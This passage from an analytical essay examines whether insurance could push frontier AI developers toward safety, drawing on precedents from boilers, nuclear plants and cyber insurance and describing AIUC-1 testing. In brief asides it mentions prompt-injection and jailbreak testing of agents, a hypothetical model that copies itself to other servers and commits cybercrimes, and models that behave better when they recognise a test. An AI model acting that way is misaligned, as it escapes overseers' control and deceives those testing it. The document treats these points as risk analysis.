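Raising the policy limit is the most direct way to increase the insurer's saving. With a limit of $2 billion, the review saves the insurer $10 million a year. With a limit of $10 billion, the insurer saves as much as society does. But Trout puts the largest property and casualty policies in the low billions, and thinks that even companies with several such policies have no more than $20 billion of cover. If 20 insurers each took $500 million of a $10 billion programme, each would again save only $2.5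 million and would prefer another insurer to pay for the review, so they would have to agree to share the cost.

Reinsurance lowers the insurer's stake. If reinsurers take three quarters of the $500 million policy, the first insurer saves about $600,000 a year by checking carefully. The reinsurers save the rest, but they usually sign one-year contracts. Molk points out in *Barriers to Insurance Innovation* that this gives them little reason to develop a kind of cover that is small today but may grow.

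A $100 million deductible makes no difference to the insurer in a $10 billion accident, because the insurer still pays its full $500 million limit. In a $200 million accident, the insurer pays $100 million instead of $200 million, so halving a 1% annual risk of that accident saves it $500,000 a year on average instead of $1 million. The developer saves the other $500,000, so the deductible shifts part of the incentive to reduce risk from the insurer to the developer.

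An insurer with a larger market share has more reason to fund research that could help every developer. Suppose there are five developers like the one in the example, and $10 million of research would halve the risk at each of them. An insurer with one of these clients saves $2.5 million a year and may not pay for the research. An insurer with all five saves $12.5 million a year and recovers the $10 million within a year. Trout compares this to fire insurance, where a company that insures a whole street benefits from protecting every house on it, while a homeowner gets no benefit from protecting the house next door.

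Finally, the insurer's profit depends on how long the client stays. The $4 million review pays for itself in two years if the developer renews at the same premium. But if rival insurers can see that the developer has fixed the flaw, they will offer a lower premium at renewal, and the developer will get the saving. An insurer therefore profits longest from a discovery when its competitors don't know about it, even though the public would benefit most if everyone knew.

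An insurer can also profit from a review that prevents no harm. Suppose two developers look the same from outside, but one has a 0.5% chance of an accident each year and the other has a 1.5% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges each $5 million a year, ignoring expenses. A rival that can tell them apart offers the safer one a policy for $3 million. The first insurer keeps the dangerous client, whose claims average $7.5 million a year, and loses an average of $2.5 million a year. This outcome, called adverse selection, gives insurers a strong reason to investigate. But sorting safe developers from dangerous ones protects the public only if the dangerous ones change what they do or cannot operate without insurance.

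### What can an insurer do with what it finds?

The table adapts five of the tools that Trout lists to an AI developer. The examples are invented.

| Tool | How an insurer might use it | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It declines to cover a developer that won't let reviewers test the final model | The developer may release the model uninsured |
| Conditions | It covers the developer only while certain filters stay on | The insurer may not know which filters work |
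| Risk-based prices | It charges less if the model resists attack in tests | The discount may be smaller than the profit from an early release |
| Monitoring | It scans the developer's systems during the year and asks for repairs | The developer controls what the insurer can see |
| Denial of claims | It refuses to pay if the developer recklessly broke the policy's terms | The victims may go without compensation |

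Prices are probably the weakest of these tools for influencing the largest developers. At a 1% yearly risk, $20 billion of cover would cost about $200 million a year before expenses. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, so the premium would have added about 4% to that budget. A developer that halved its risk would save $100 million a year, but it might give up that saving to release a model a month before its rivals. An insurer's conditions, or its refusal to insure, are harder to ignore if the developer needs the cover.

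When an insurer denies a claim, a rich developer must pay the victims itself, which gives it a good reason to follow the policy's terms. But if the developer is already bankrupt, it loses nothing more from the denial, and its victims go without the insurance money.

All five tools depend on the developer being liable for the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, uses this point to argue that insurance alone would not make AI companies bear the costs of the harm they cause.

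### When does insurance make an industry safer?

Insurance can make a developer less careful, so an insurer's checks make the public safer overall only if they reduce the risk of an accident by more than the insurance raised it. Suppose an uninsured developer has a 1% chance of an accident, which rises to 1.3% when it buys cover and becomes less careful. If the insurer's checks then cut the chance by 0.5 percentage points, it falls to 0.8%, and the public is safer than it was without the insurance. If they cut it by only 0.2 points, it falls to 1.1%. The insurer could still truthfully say that its checks prevent accidents, but the public would be safer if the developer had never bought the policy.

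Trout's framework compares the care companies take with the care they would take if they judged risks correctly and paid for all the harm they caused. Companies often fall short of that standard. Insurance lowers their care further through moral hazard, and the insurer's efforts raise it again. Insurance reduces harm only when those efforts outweigh the moral hazard. It can't improve on a company that is already careful enough, so the first step is to establish why companies in an industry take too little care.

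He expects insurers to add little where a product harms the people who buy it, since customers already push the maker to fix it. Insurers could help most with rare accidents that harm outsiders and cost more than $100 million. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. His framework covers accidents only, since a company cannot insure itself against harm it causes on purpose.

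### Does the framework fit frontier AI?

Trout finds several reasons why frontier developers may take too little care over catastrophes:

- They are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and preventing a very unlikely disaster wins few customers.
- A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, but competitors can copy much of the result.
- One company's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, and each company would like the others to pay for preventing it.
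- Founders of young companies tend to be optimists, and the company most willing to press ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" priority when the survey's examples of such research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes to suggest that catastrophes are the neglected part. This evidence is thin because researchers commonly want more research, and the survey did not measure what developers spend.

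To his surprise, Trout did not find that most large developers would be unable to pay. He had previously treated this inability, called judgment-proofness, as the main problem, as Weil does. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each absorb a $20 billion judgment. In 2025, he thought such a judgment might bankrupt several start-ups and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups' finances change quickly, and Anthropic's funds are now several times $20 billion.

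In the invented example, a developer that could pay the $9.5 billion above the policy limit would itself save $47.5 million a year from the review, so it should commission the review without prompting from an insurer. If it doesn't, the likely reason is haste or misjudgement.

Trout expects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. In that case, a premium of $200 million a year may not change their behaviour either. Trout partly concedes this, writing that if an insurer only charged a fair premium, companies in a race would face the same choice between speed and safety as before.

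Trout's case therefore rests on the other things insurers can do, such as paying for safety research, writing safety rules and refusing cover. An insurer doesn't care which client wins the race, so it could hold all of them to a minimum standard. He expects insurance to raise that minimum, but does not claim it would produce the ideal level of care.

He also thinks insurers judge rare disasters better than start-ups do. Insurers use statistics where a founder may rely on instinct, and regulators test whether insurers could survive bad years. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. That rule is reassuring about moderately rare losses, but an insurer could meet it while ignoring a catastrophe it expected once in 1,000 years.

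Trout concludes that governments would have to intervene, because developers have little reason to buy catastrophe cover and insurers are reluctant to sell it. He proposes requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they jointly own.

Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which both certifies and insures AI systems, so laws that require AI insurance could benefit his employer. He did the research before he joined, with money from other organisations. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with AIUC's founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, makes a similar case for a general audience. Dattani also sits on METR's board. Some of Trout's conclusions do not obviously help AIUC. For example, he sees little reason for governments to intervene in insurance for small and medium product accidents,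 the insurance that AIUC and its competitors were selling when he wrote.

### Would compulsory insurance produce more honest reviews?

Weil proposes a similar policy, in which frontier developers must carry liability insurance and the insurers do the checking. He argues that an insurer, unlike an auditor that the developer chooses and pays, has reasons to avoid error in both directions. If it charges too little, it loses money on claims, and if it charges too much, the developer goes to a competitor.

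Under his plan, an insurer would set the premium from facts it can observe before any accident, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer offers the model. It would charge extra for uncertainty. Suppose the insurer in the example can't tell whether the yearly risk is 0.5% or 1.5%, and charges $7.5 million to be safe. A developer that opens its systems to testing and proves that the risk is 0.5% would save $5 million a year. Secrecy would therefore cost the developer money, whereas hiding a problem from an auditor may get it a better report.

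Weil also thinks the government's job would be easier than licensing auditors. It would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without deciding which models are safe. This is simpler, but it still takes some expertise. Officials would need an idea of how much harm a model could do before setting the minimum, and they would have to know whether an insurer's estimates were reasonable before concluding that it held enough capital.

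The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Weil says an amendment could connect this requirement to insurance.

The biggest problem for Trout's argument is that developers would also shop around for insurers. They would look for the lowest premium, which may come from whichever insurer most underestimates the risk. Unlike a lenient auditor, that insurer will eventually lose money from its mistake, but this could take a very long time. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. During those years, an insurer that charges half of what it should would look successful. Trout notes that individual underwriters have a reason to sell more policies now and leave the losses to their successors. He also thinks that experienced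 insurers have learned to charge more when they are unsure, which should limit the problem.

Weil's argument is therefore strongest for harms that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. He calls these the insurable layer. He accepts that the threat of larger catastrophes would barely affect the premium, but argues that the same precautions often prevent both. For example, tighter containment of AI agents reduces ordinary hacking claims and might also prevent a catastrophe. This seems right for containment and for security against theft. It is less convincing for safeguards that stop an AI system from helping someone build a biological weapon, because they might not prevent any ordinary claims.

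### Why might insurers not look closely?

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz has argued against regulation by insurance with two different co-authors. With Kenneth Abraham, he collected cases from many kinds of insurance. According to Trout's summary, their examples include insurers that failed to limit moral hazard, underpriced policies to win customers, did not cooperate with one another and encouraged clients to adopt safety measures just for show.

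Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) apply the argument to AI in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, mainly by analogy with insurance against hacking. They predict that insurers will set AI premiums from crude measures such as a company's size and industry, because a proper assessment requires experts whom most insurers do not employ and whom an insurer trying to grow quickly will be reluctant to pay for. A developer would then pay the same premium whether or not it invested in safety.

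Clients may also object to a thorough review. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect clients and insurance brokers to press insurers for quick, unobtrusive assessments. In Weil's scheme, a secretive developer would pay $7.5 million until it opened its systems to testing. But if another insurer offered cover for $5 million after a short questionnaire, the developer could save $2.5 million and keep its secrets.

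Research has a similar problem. An insurer that spends $10 million finding out which safeguard works will write that safeguard into its policies, where competitors can read it and copy it for nothing. Trout acknowledges that cooperation between insurers on safety research is the exception.

Trout answers the objection about crude prices by saying that they still rise with a company's activity. If every developer pays more as it grows, the industry has some reason to slow down or to prove that its technology is safe. The effect depends on how insurers measure activity. A premium based on revenue would do nothing to prevent Trout's example of a model escaping during testing, because a model not yet on sale earns no revenue. A premium based on computing power would do better, but would still charge careful and careless developers the same.

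He also thinks insurers can assess AI better than the comparison with hacking suggests, because they can attack a working AI system in tests without waiting for accidents. He says cyber insurers have improved too, and now scan their clients' systems continuously. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make two-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. For AI, cheap tests may help with common failures, but METR's widely varying results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that even specialists can find test results hard to interpret.

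Insurers can also avoid reviewing AI systems by refusing to cover them. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), they are excluding AI risks instead of setting standards for them. An exclusion costs much less than a review and protects the insurer just as well.

### When lawyers cost less than safety

Suppose the insurer in the invented example spends $500,000 on lawyers instead of $4 million on a review, and the lawyers halve the victims' chance of winning in court. Average claims fall from $5 million a year to $2.5 million, as they would after the review, but the chance of an accident is still 1%. The legal work also makes the review less attractive, because halving that chance would now save the insurer only $1.25 million a year.

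Schwarcz and Wolff say this has happened in insurance against hacking, where insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of a break-in. The lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because victims could use the record in court. Trout agrees that this happens and that it prevents companies from learning from their mistakes. *The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further and suggests that insurers may sustain long-term risks because their business depends on them. This has some logic, since an insurer that sets its price by adding a fixed percentage to expected claims earns less from a safer client. But Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, argue that competition favours insurers who can offer more cover for less money, which they can do partly by reducing risk.

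Trout proposes making companies disclose incidents and holding developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of negligence. Such liability would remove the argument over whether the developer was careless, but lawyers could still dispute whether its model caused the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff also want mandatory incident reporting, partly because it would give insurers better data. They would also have regulators require audits and tests, though they accept that regulators are also unsure which safeguards work.

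The two sides are partly describing different markets. Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction is convincing for a market where many insurers compete, limits are low, and clients can leave every year. In the example, an insurer in that market would not pay even for a $4 million review. Trout's single specialised insurer would have a large limit and every major developer as a client, so it could afford both the reviews and the research. But Weil relies on competition to keep premiums accurate, and Trout's plan removes most of it. With no rival to take its safest clients, the insurer could charge every developer a high premium without finding out which were dangerous.

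## Have insurers made other dangerous industries safer?

Trout and his critics base their predictions about AI on insurers' record in other industries. That record is hard to interpret because new technology, laws and customers can make an industry safer while insurers are inspecting it. The best evidence would compare similar companies with and without an insurer's checks, much as the Gujarat researchers compared plants under two systems of audit. Supporters of insurance rarely offer such a comparison for their best-known examples.

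### Boilers and electrical goods

Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors looked for faults such as cracks and corrosion, and it could refuse to cover an owner who wouldn't make repairs. Weil credits insurers with building the inspection regimes for boilers and pressure vessels, but gives no accident figures.

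The inspections plausibly made boilers safer. A trained inspector can find a crack in a boiler, and the owner knows how to repair it. But better steel and state safety codes also helped. Comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones would not fully isolate the effect of inspections, because careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance.

In 1894, fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Weil says the insurers wanted honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests, so it has the same apparent conflict of interest as an AI auditor. Weil thinks buyers' demand for safe products keeps the arrangement working.

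UL's history is weaker evidence for insurance than it first appears. It shows that insurers will pay for a testing laboratory when they face a new and expensive hazard. But if UL stayed strict after manufacturers began to pay, insurers' money was not essential to keeping it strict. Jiang and colleagues compared bond ratings before and after a change in who paid, but Weil doesn't make that comparison for UL.

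### Cars

Car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which tests cars and publishes safety ratings. The IIHS can't make a manufacturer change a car, but buyers can see a bad rating and choose another model. Because insurers share the cost, none of them has to pay for research that its competitors then use for free.

Trout says that insurers' work on crash ratings and their lobbying for compulsory airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. He dates this work to the years after the Second World War, so it cannot explain the earlier part of the fall. Better roads, seat belts, drink-driving laws and emergency medicine also saved lives, and Trout does not estimate how much of the fall insurers caused.

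The evidence about individual drivers is better. Trout cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of US drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. The drivers who volunteered were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer under monitoring. They may have driven more carefully only while the insurer was watching, but even that effect would be useful to an AI insurer.

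Insurance without monitoring can make an activity less safe. Trout also cites Cohen and Dehejia, who studied traffic deaths and found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard.

### Workplaces and pollution

In the 1910s, US states began requiring employers to pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers that took on this cost sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout says better technology and safety practices then halved injury rates between 1926 and 1945. He presents this as a success for insurers once the law had made liability clear.

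A halving over 19 years is a fall of about 3.6% a year. Inspectors could have caused some of it, but so could newer machines, pressure from unions, and a shift of workers out of the most dangerous jobs. The law also made employers pay for injuries, which gave them a reason to prevent injuries whether or not they bought insurance. The figures begin more than a decade after the first of these laws, so they can't show what changed when the insurers arrived. Comparing insured employers with similar ones that paid their own claims would be more informative.

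Researchers have studied pollution insurance more directly. According to Trout, they found that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, or at best helped a little, while insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appeared to reduce harm. This fits his argument that insurers try harder when a single claim could be very expensive.

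### Nuclear power stations

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a joint venture of several insurers, covers only the nuclear industry. It has a monopoly on some legally required coverage, and its staff include nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants. They give each plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium.

The insurer's ratings seem to measure safety. Trout reports that they correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. The insurer's engineers could be relying on the NRC's reports, but INPO usually keeps its index private, so the correlation with the index is stronger evidence. It suggests that an insurer can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one even when serious accidents are too rare to show the difference.

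It's harder to show that the inspections made the plants safer. Trout says that critical safety incidents at US plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the regulator tightened its rules and the industry set up INPO to raise its own standards. The accident also destroyed a new reactor, which gave plant owners good reason to be careful even without encouragement from insurers.

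Premiums have not always rewarded good management either. In a 1981 study for the NRC, Chernick and colleagues cited a 1974 account in which liability premiums varied mainly with the reactor's size and the population and property nearby. An owner can't move a reactor, so such premiums give the owner little reason to run the plant better.

### Did nuclear insurers judge the risk better than the government?

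Trout says insurers estimated that a serious nuclear accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), while the latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. He concludes that the government's estimate was badly wrong, and that the insurers' estimate was roughly right and their pricing already accurate in the 1970s.

Chernick and colleagues inferred this estimate from the insurers' 1981 premiums; the insurers did not publish it themselves. The average liability premium was $380,000 per reactor. About 30% covered expenses, which left $266,000 a year for claims. If a major accident cost the insurers $92.5 million, they would break even with one such accident in about 350 reactor-years. Chernick and colleagues adjusted for investment income and refunds to customers, did similar calculations for property insurance,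 and settled on one accident in about 400 reactor-years, with extreme estimates of around one in 200 and one in 750.

By 1981, insurers knew about Three Mile Island. Ordinary US commercial reactors had then run for 517 reactor-years and had one accident serious enough to close a reactor permanently, the kind Chernick and colleagues were studying. Anyone could have used that record to estimate a risk of about 1 in 500 per reactor-year. The 1981 premiums therefore don't show that insurers foresaw the danger or priced it accurately in the 1970s.

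The two estimates also describe different events. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a reactor core melting. The insurers charged for accidents that would lead to very large claims, and the study assumed that major damage to a reactor was much more likely than the accidents it examined. Chernick and colleagues warned that the figures were "not strictly comparable".

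Premiums from before the Three Mile Island accident are a fairer test. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) describes a calculation that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, presented in 1973 at a licensing hearing for the plant. The highest layers of liability cover then cost $1,000 for each $1 million. After expenses, $580 was left for claims, which implied a 1 in 1,700 chance each year of an accident large enough to reach those layers.

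Three Mile Island was a smaller accident by this measure, with damage claims settled for $25 million. Wood used the same method to estimate what insurers had been charging to cover an accident of that size, and compared the estimate with the Reactor Safety Study and the actual record.

| Basis of the estimate | Type of accident | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' premiums in 1973 | $25 million in damage claims | 1 in 1,060 reactor-years |
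| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | $25 million in damage claims | 1 in 33,000 |
| What had happened by Three Mile Island | $25 million in damage claims | 1 in about 500 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Insurers' premiums in 1981 | Very large insurance claim | 1 in about 400 |

In the like-for-like comparison in the first three rows, both estimates were too optimistic, the insurers' by a factor of about two and the government study's by a factor of 66. The chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years would have been about 38% if the insurers' figure had been right, and 1.5% if the government's had been.

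This is good evidence against the government's estimate, but a single accident can't show that the insurers' estimate was accurate. A premium can also include a profit or a charge for taking on an unusual risk. Wood quotes the manager of the nuclear insurance pools as saying that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 is based on exactly that price, so it may reflect only the lowest price insurers would accept.

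Trout also relies on NRC's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992), which estimates the risk from events that could have led to core damage. Experts can disagree about how close such an event came to disaster. According to a letter released by the NRC (1983), INPO thought an earlier estimate of this kind was thirty times too high. But two choices lowered INPO's own estimate: it gave credit for improvements made since Three Mile Island, and it counted reactor-years up to 1982 without counting the near misses from 1979 to 1982.

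Trout is therefore right that nuclear insurers' prices were closer to the truth than the government's main study, though the 1973 premiums are much stronger evidence for this than the figure of 1 in 400. But a plant's operators cannot learn what to repair from an accurate average price.

Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't considered. Trout reports that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost, even though earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses.

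### Cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is a closer precedent for AI than insurance for boilers or reactors, because the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt to new defences. Insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires in which clients described their own security. A client could exaggerate, misunderstand its own systems, or change them a week after answering.

Collecting more data did not necessarily help. Trout cites a 2021 study by Talesh and Cunningham, which found that new technology had changed how insurers advertised and priced policies but had little effect on their behaviour. Trout also says that after a cyberattack, the insurer's lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was hacked.

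Trout notes that insurers have since begun to scan clients' systems continuously, with help from the cloud companies that host them. Insurers have also agreed on some controls that clients must have, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and endpoint detection, which monitors individual computers for signs of an intrusion. Trout also credits laws that require companies to disclose break-ins, because a company gains less from hiding poor security if it has to report the break-ins anyway.

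These are sensible changes, but the evidence that they prevent hacking is weak. Trout's main figures are loss ratios, which measure claims as a share of premiums. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. Trout reports that the cyber insurance industry's ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic, and has since returned to its earlier level.

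A loss ratio shows whether insurers are making money. It falls if clients become safer, but it also falls if insurers charge more or exclude the most expensive losses. Cyber insurers raised their prices quickly after the bad years, and their policies contain extensive exclusions. Trout acknowledges that the figures are weak evidence of whether insurers price individual clients correctly. A better test of the new requirements would be whether companies that adopted them had fewer break-ins than similar companies that did not.

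### Directors' and officers' insurance

Directors' and officers' insurers could reduce claims from shareholder lawsuits by demanding better financial controls or charging badly run companies more. According to Trout, Baker and Griffith found in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006) that these insurers often failed to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate misconduct.

One likely reason is that the executives an insurer would monitor also help choose the insurer, and they can prefer one that asks fewer questions. Misconduct is also harder to inspect than a boiler because it depends on what a few people decide in private. Trout cites a similar finding by Talesh that insurers covering employers against claims from employees mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits instead of treating staff better.

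Some of the biggest risks from AI come from decisions by a developer's leaders, such as whether to release a model before its safeguards are ready. An insurer that tests only the model would miss those decisions, but if it asked about them, the leaders might choose a different insurer.

### Do the conditions for success hold for frontier AI?

Four conditions recur in the more successful cases: an inspector can measure the hazard, losses happen often enough to learn from, the law is clear about who pays, and there are only a few insurers or they share their work. The table gives a rough judgement for each industry.

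| Industry | Can an inspector measure the hazard? | Are losses frequent? | Is it clear who pays? | Are insurers few, or do they share their work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, a specialist insurer led inspections |
| Electrical goods | Yes | Yes | Yes, for insured buildings | Yes, through UL |
| Cars | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, through the IIHS |
| Workplaces | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
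| Nuclear power | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes, through ANI |
| Hacking | Partly | Yes | Often disputed | Only a little |
| Corporate misconduct | Rarely | Fairly | Often disputed | Only a little |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Only smaller ones | Often disputed | Not yet |

The pattern is only suggestive because there are so few cases, and people who write about insurance tend to choose memorable successes and failures. Insurers may not need frequent losses to improve safety if, as in nuclear power, they can inspect the plants and expect to keep their clients for decades. The pollution studies also support this, since insurance seemed to work better for rare, expensive accidents. But rare losses make it much harder for anyone else to check whether the insurer is doing a good job.

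Trout adds a fifth condition, that policyholders own the insurer. He says nearly all the most prominent successes involve such insurers, called mutuals, because members gain directly from preventing one another's accidents and can pressure careless colleagues. ANI is an exception, since investors own it. Its specialist staff and monopoly may matter more than who owns it.

For frontier AI, the first condition holds for common failures because insurers can use the cheap test attacks that Trout recommends. An insurer could learn in an afternoon how often a model gives customers wrong answers, whereas nobody could test a nuclear reactor by trying to make it melt down. But a model might behave better when it recognises a test, a problem that boiler inspectors do not face.

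Small losses are also becoming common enough to study. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and found that reported cases were growing by about 30% to 62% a year, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He warns that the growth partly reflects wider use of AI and better reporting, so insurers shouldn't treat the figures as estimates of losses.

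In one of the databases, incidents involving systems without human oversight were more than twice as likely to cause physical harm as those involving fully supervised systems. Before requiring supervision on this basis, an insurer would need to check whether the unsupervised systems were doing more dangerous jobs, such as driving cars.

Eling thinks insurers can cover operational errors with clear causes and limited costs, some liability claims, and hacking that uses AI. He is much less optimistic about extreme accidents with little historical data, and about failures that affect many organisations at once. If thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one fault could produce thousands of claims in a week. Car insurers don't usually face this problem, because most crashes are independent of each other.

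Eling thinks unclear responsibility also makes AI losses hard to insure. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital might blame the developer, the business that deployed the agent, or the person who gave it instructions. In workers' compensation, by contrast, lawmakers decided who would pay before the insurers' engineers went into the factories. Until courts or lawmakers decide who pays for AI losses, an insurer may save more by arguing about responsibility than by preventing accidents.

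Insurers could cooperate more easily than in most industries because there are so few frontier developers. The single insurer that Trout proposes could employ its own AI specialists, as ANI employs nuclear engineers. For now, start-ups such as AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch compete to help insurers price AI risks and provide cover for them.

Even a specialist insurer would have less influence over AI developers than American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has over power companies. Chernick and colleagues noted that regulated utilities generally had no opportunity to "strike it rich" with a nuclear plant, so a utility gave up relatively little when it shut a reactor for repairs. An AI developer could lose far more from a month's delay than it would save on its premium.

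## How do insurers examine AI systems today, and how much do they cover?

Most AI insurance on sale covers businesses that use AI systems or build products on someone else's model. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for work such as customer support and sales, says it was the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. Before it got the policy, its agents had to go through more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Developers of frontier models face much larger and less predictable claims, and such tests reveal little about those claims.

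### From application to price

An insurer first needs to know which model the system runs on, what tools and data it can reach, and what the business uses it for. The insurer then tests the system, estimates how often it will fail and what a failure will cost, and sets a price.

Air Canada had to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had invented, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Suppose another airline wants to insure a chatbot that answers 1 million customers a year. The insurer asks the chatbot 5,000 realistic questions, and it makes five costly mistakes, which suggests 1,000 a year. At an average of $400 each, these would cost the airline $400,000 a year. The airline agrees to pay the first $100,000, leaving $300,000 for the insurer. If the insurer aims to spend 60% of its premiums on claims, it would charge $500,000.

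Five mistakes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 320 to 2,330 mistakes a year, or from $130,000 to $930,000 in losses. The insurer can charge extra for this uncertainty or run more tests. If it found 50 mistakes in 50,000 questions, the interval would narrow to between about 740 and 1,320 mistakes a year.

More tests help because these mistakes are common and each one costs little. Suppose each conversation also had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a $300 million loss. That would add $300,000 to the average annual loss, but 5,000 test questions would have only a 1 in 200,000 chance of revealing the problem.

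Simulated attacks are harder to turn into a price. If 50 of 5,000 attacks on the chatbot succeed, the insurer learns that 1% of those attacks work, but not how many attackers the airline will face next year.

Insurers often have to borrow such numbers from other risks or assume them, according to *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026). Dawson and Wahl write for Armilla, which sells AI insurance. They say Armilla bases both terms and price on measurements of a model's performance and on the client's controls and governance. Armilla also accepts tests and certificates from other firms, including certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

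Using existing certificates is cheaper than repeating the work, but Armilla then depends on how strict the certifier was, and the client probably chose and paid the certifier. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, so an insurer cannot use it to estimate how often a particular agent will fail. Armilla could show that its method works by publishing evidence that clients with better assessment results make fewer claims.

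Munich Re's policy, which pays if a model falls below an agreed accuracy, should be easier to price. If a bank's model has to catch 95% of fraudulent payments, for example, an insurer could run it on several years of past payments and count the months in which it would have missed the target. The estimate would be reliable only while new frauds resemble old ones.

### What does AIUC-1 test, and who does the testing?

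AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, says in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that an audit firm collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance.

Schellman was the first authorised auditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar service, in which BSI assesses a client's governance, policies and operational controls. According to Sensiba, another audit firm, auditors must also review the working product's code, configuration and logs.

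In the technical tests, AIUC tries to make the agent misbehave. A tester might hide an instruction in an email the agent will read (prompt injection) or persuade the agent to ignore its rules (a jailbreak). ElevenLabs says the standard addresses both attacks, as well as unauthorised use of tools. The standard also requires tests for harmful answers and answers outside the agent's job.

Companies must have outside experts test how the agent uses its tools at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. LatticeFlow AI says the same interval applies to tests for harmful outputs, such as bias, deception and high-risk advice.

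These tests are sensible for a customer-service agent but much less useful for judging whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society, so a certificate does not prove that anyone tested the relevant safeguards by attacking them.

The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", which gives the company more choice. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for audit and advisory firms, announced that its platform had passed. A customer would still need to check that the certificate covers the version and tools the customer plans to use.

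AIUC's several roles create a further conflict, because it could lose both a certification client and an insurance client if its test is strict. Its founders reply that AIUC would itself lose money if an agent it certified caused harm. But AIUC says its policies cover losses of up to $50 million with backing from other insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Those insurers would probably bear most of the loss on a full claim, since the $15 million AIUC raised at its launch would cover less than a third of it.

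Those insurers have a strong reason to check AIUC's tests for themselves. They might also look at who owns the company. According to Fortune (2025), its early investors include Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. There is no sign that these ties have affected a result, but they would matter if AIUC assessed Anthropic or an agent built on Anthropic's models.

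### Conditions and proof of loss

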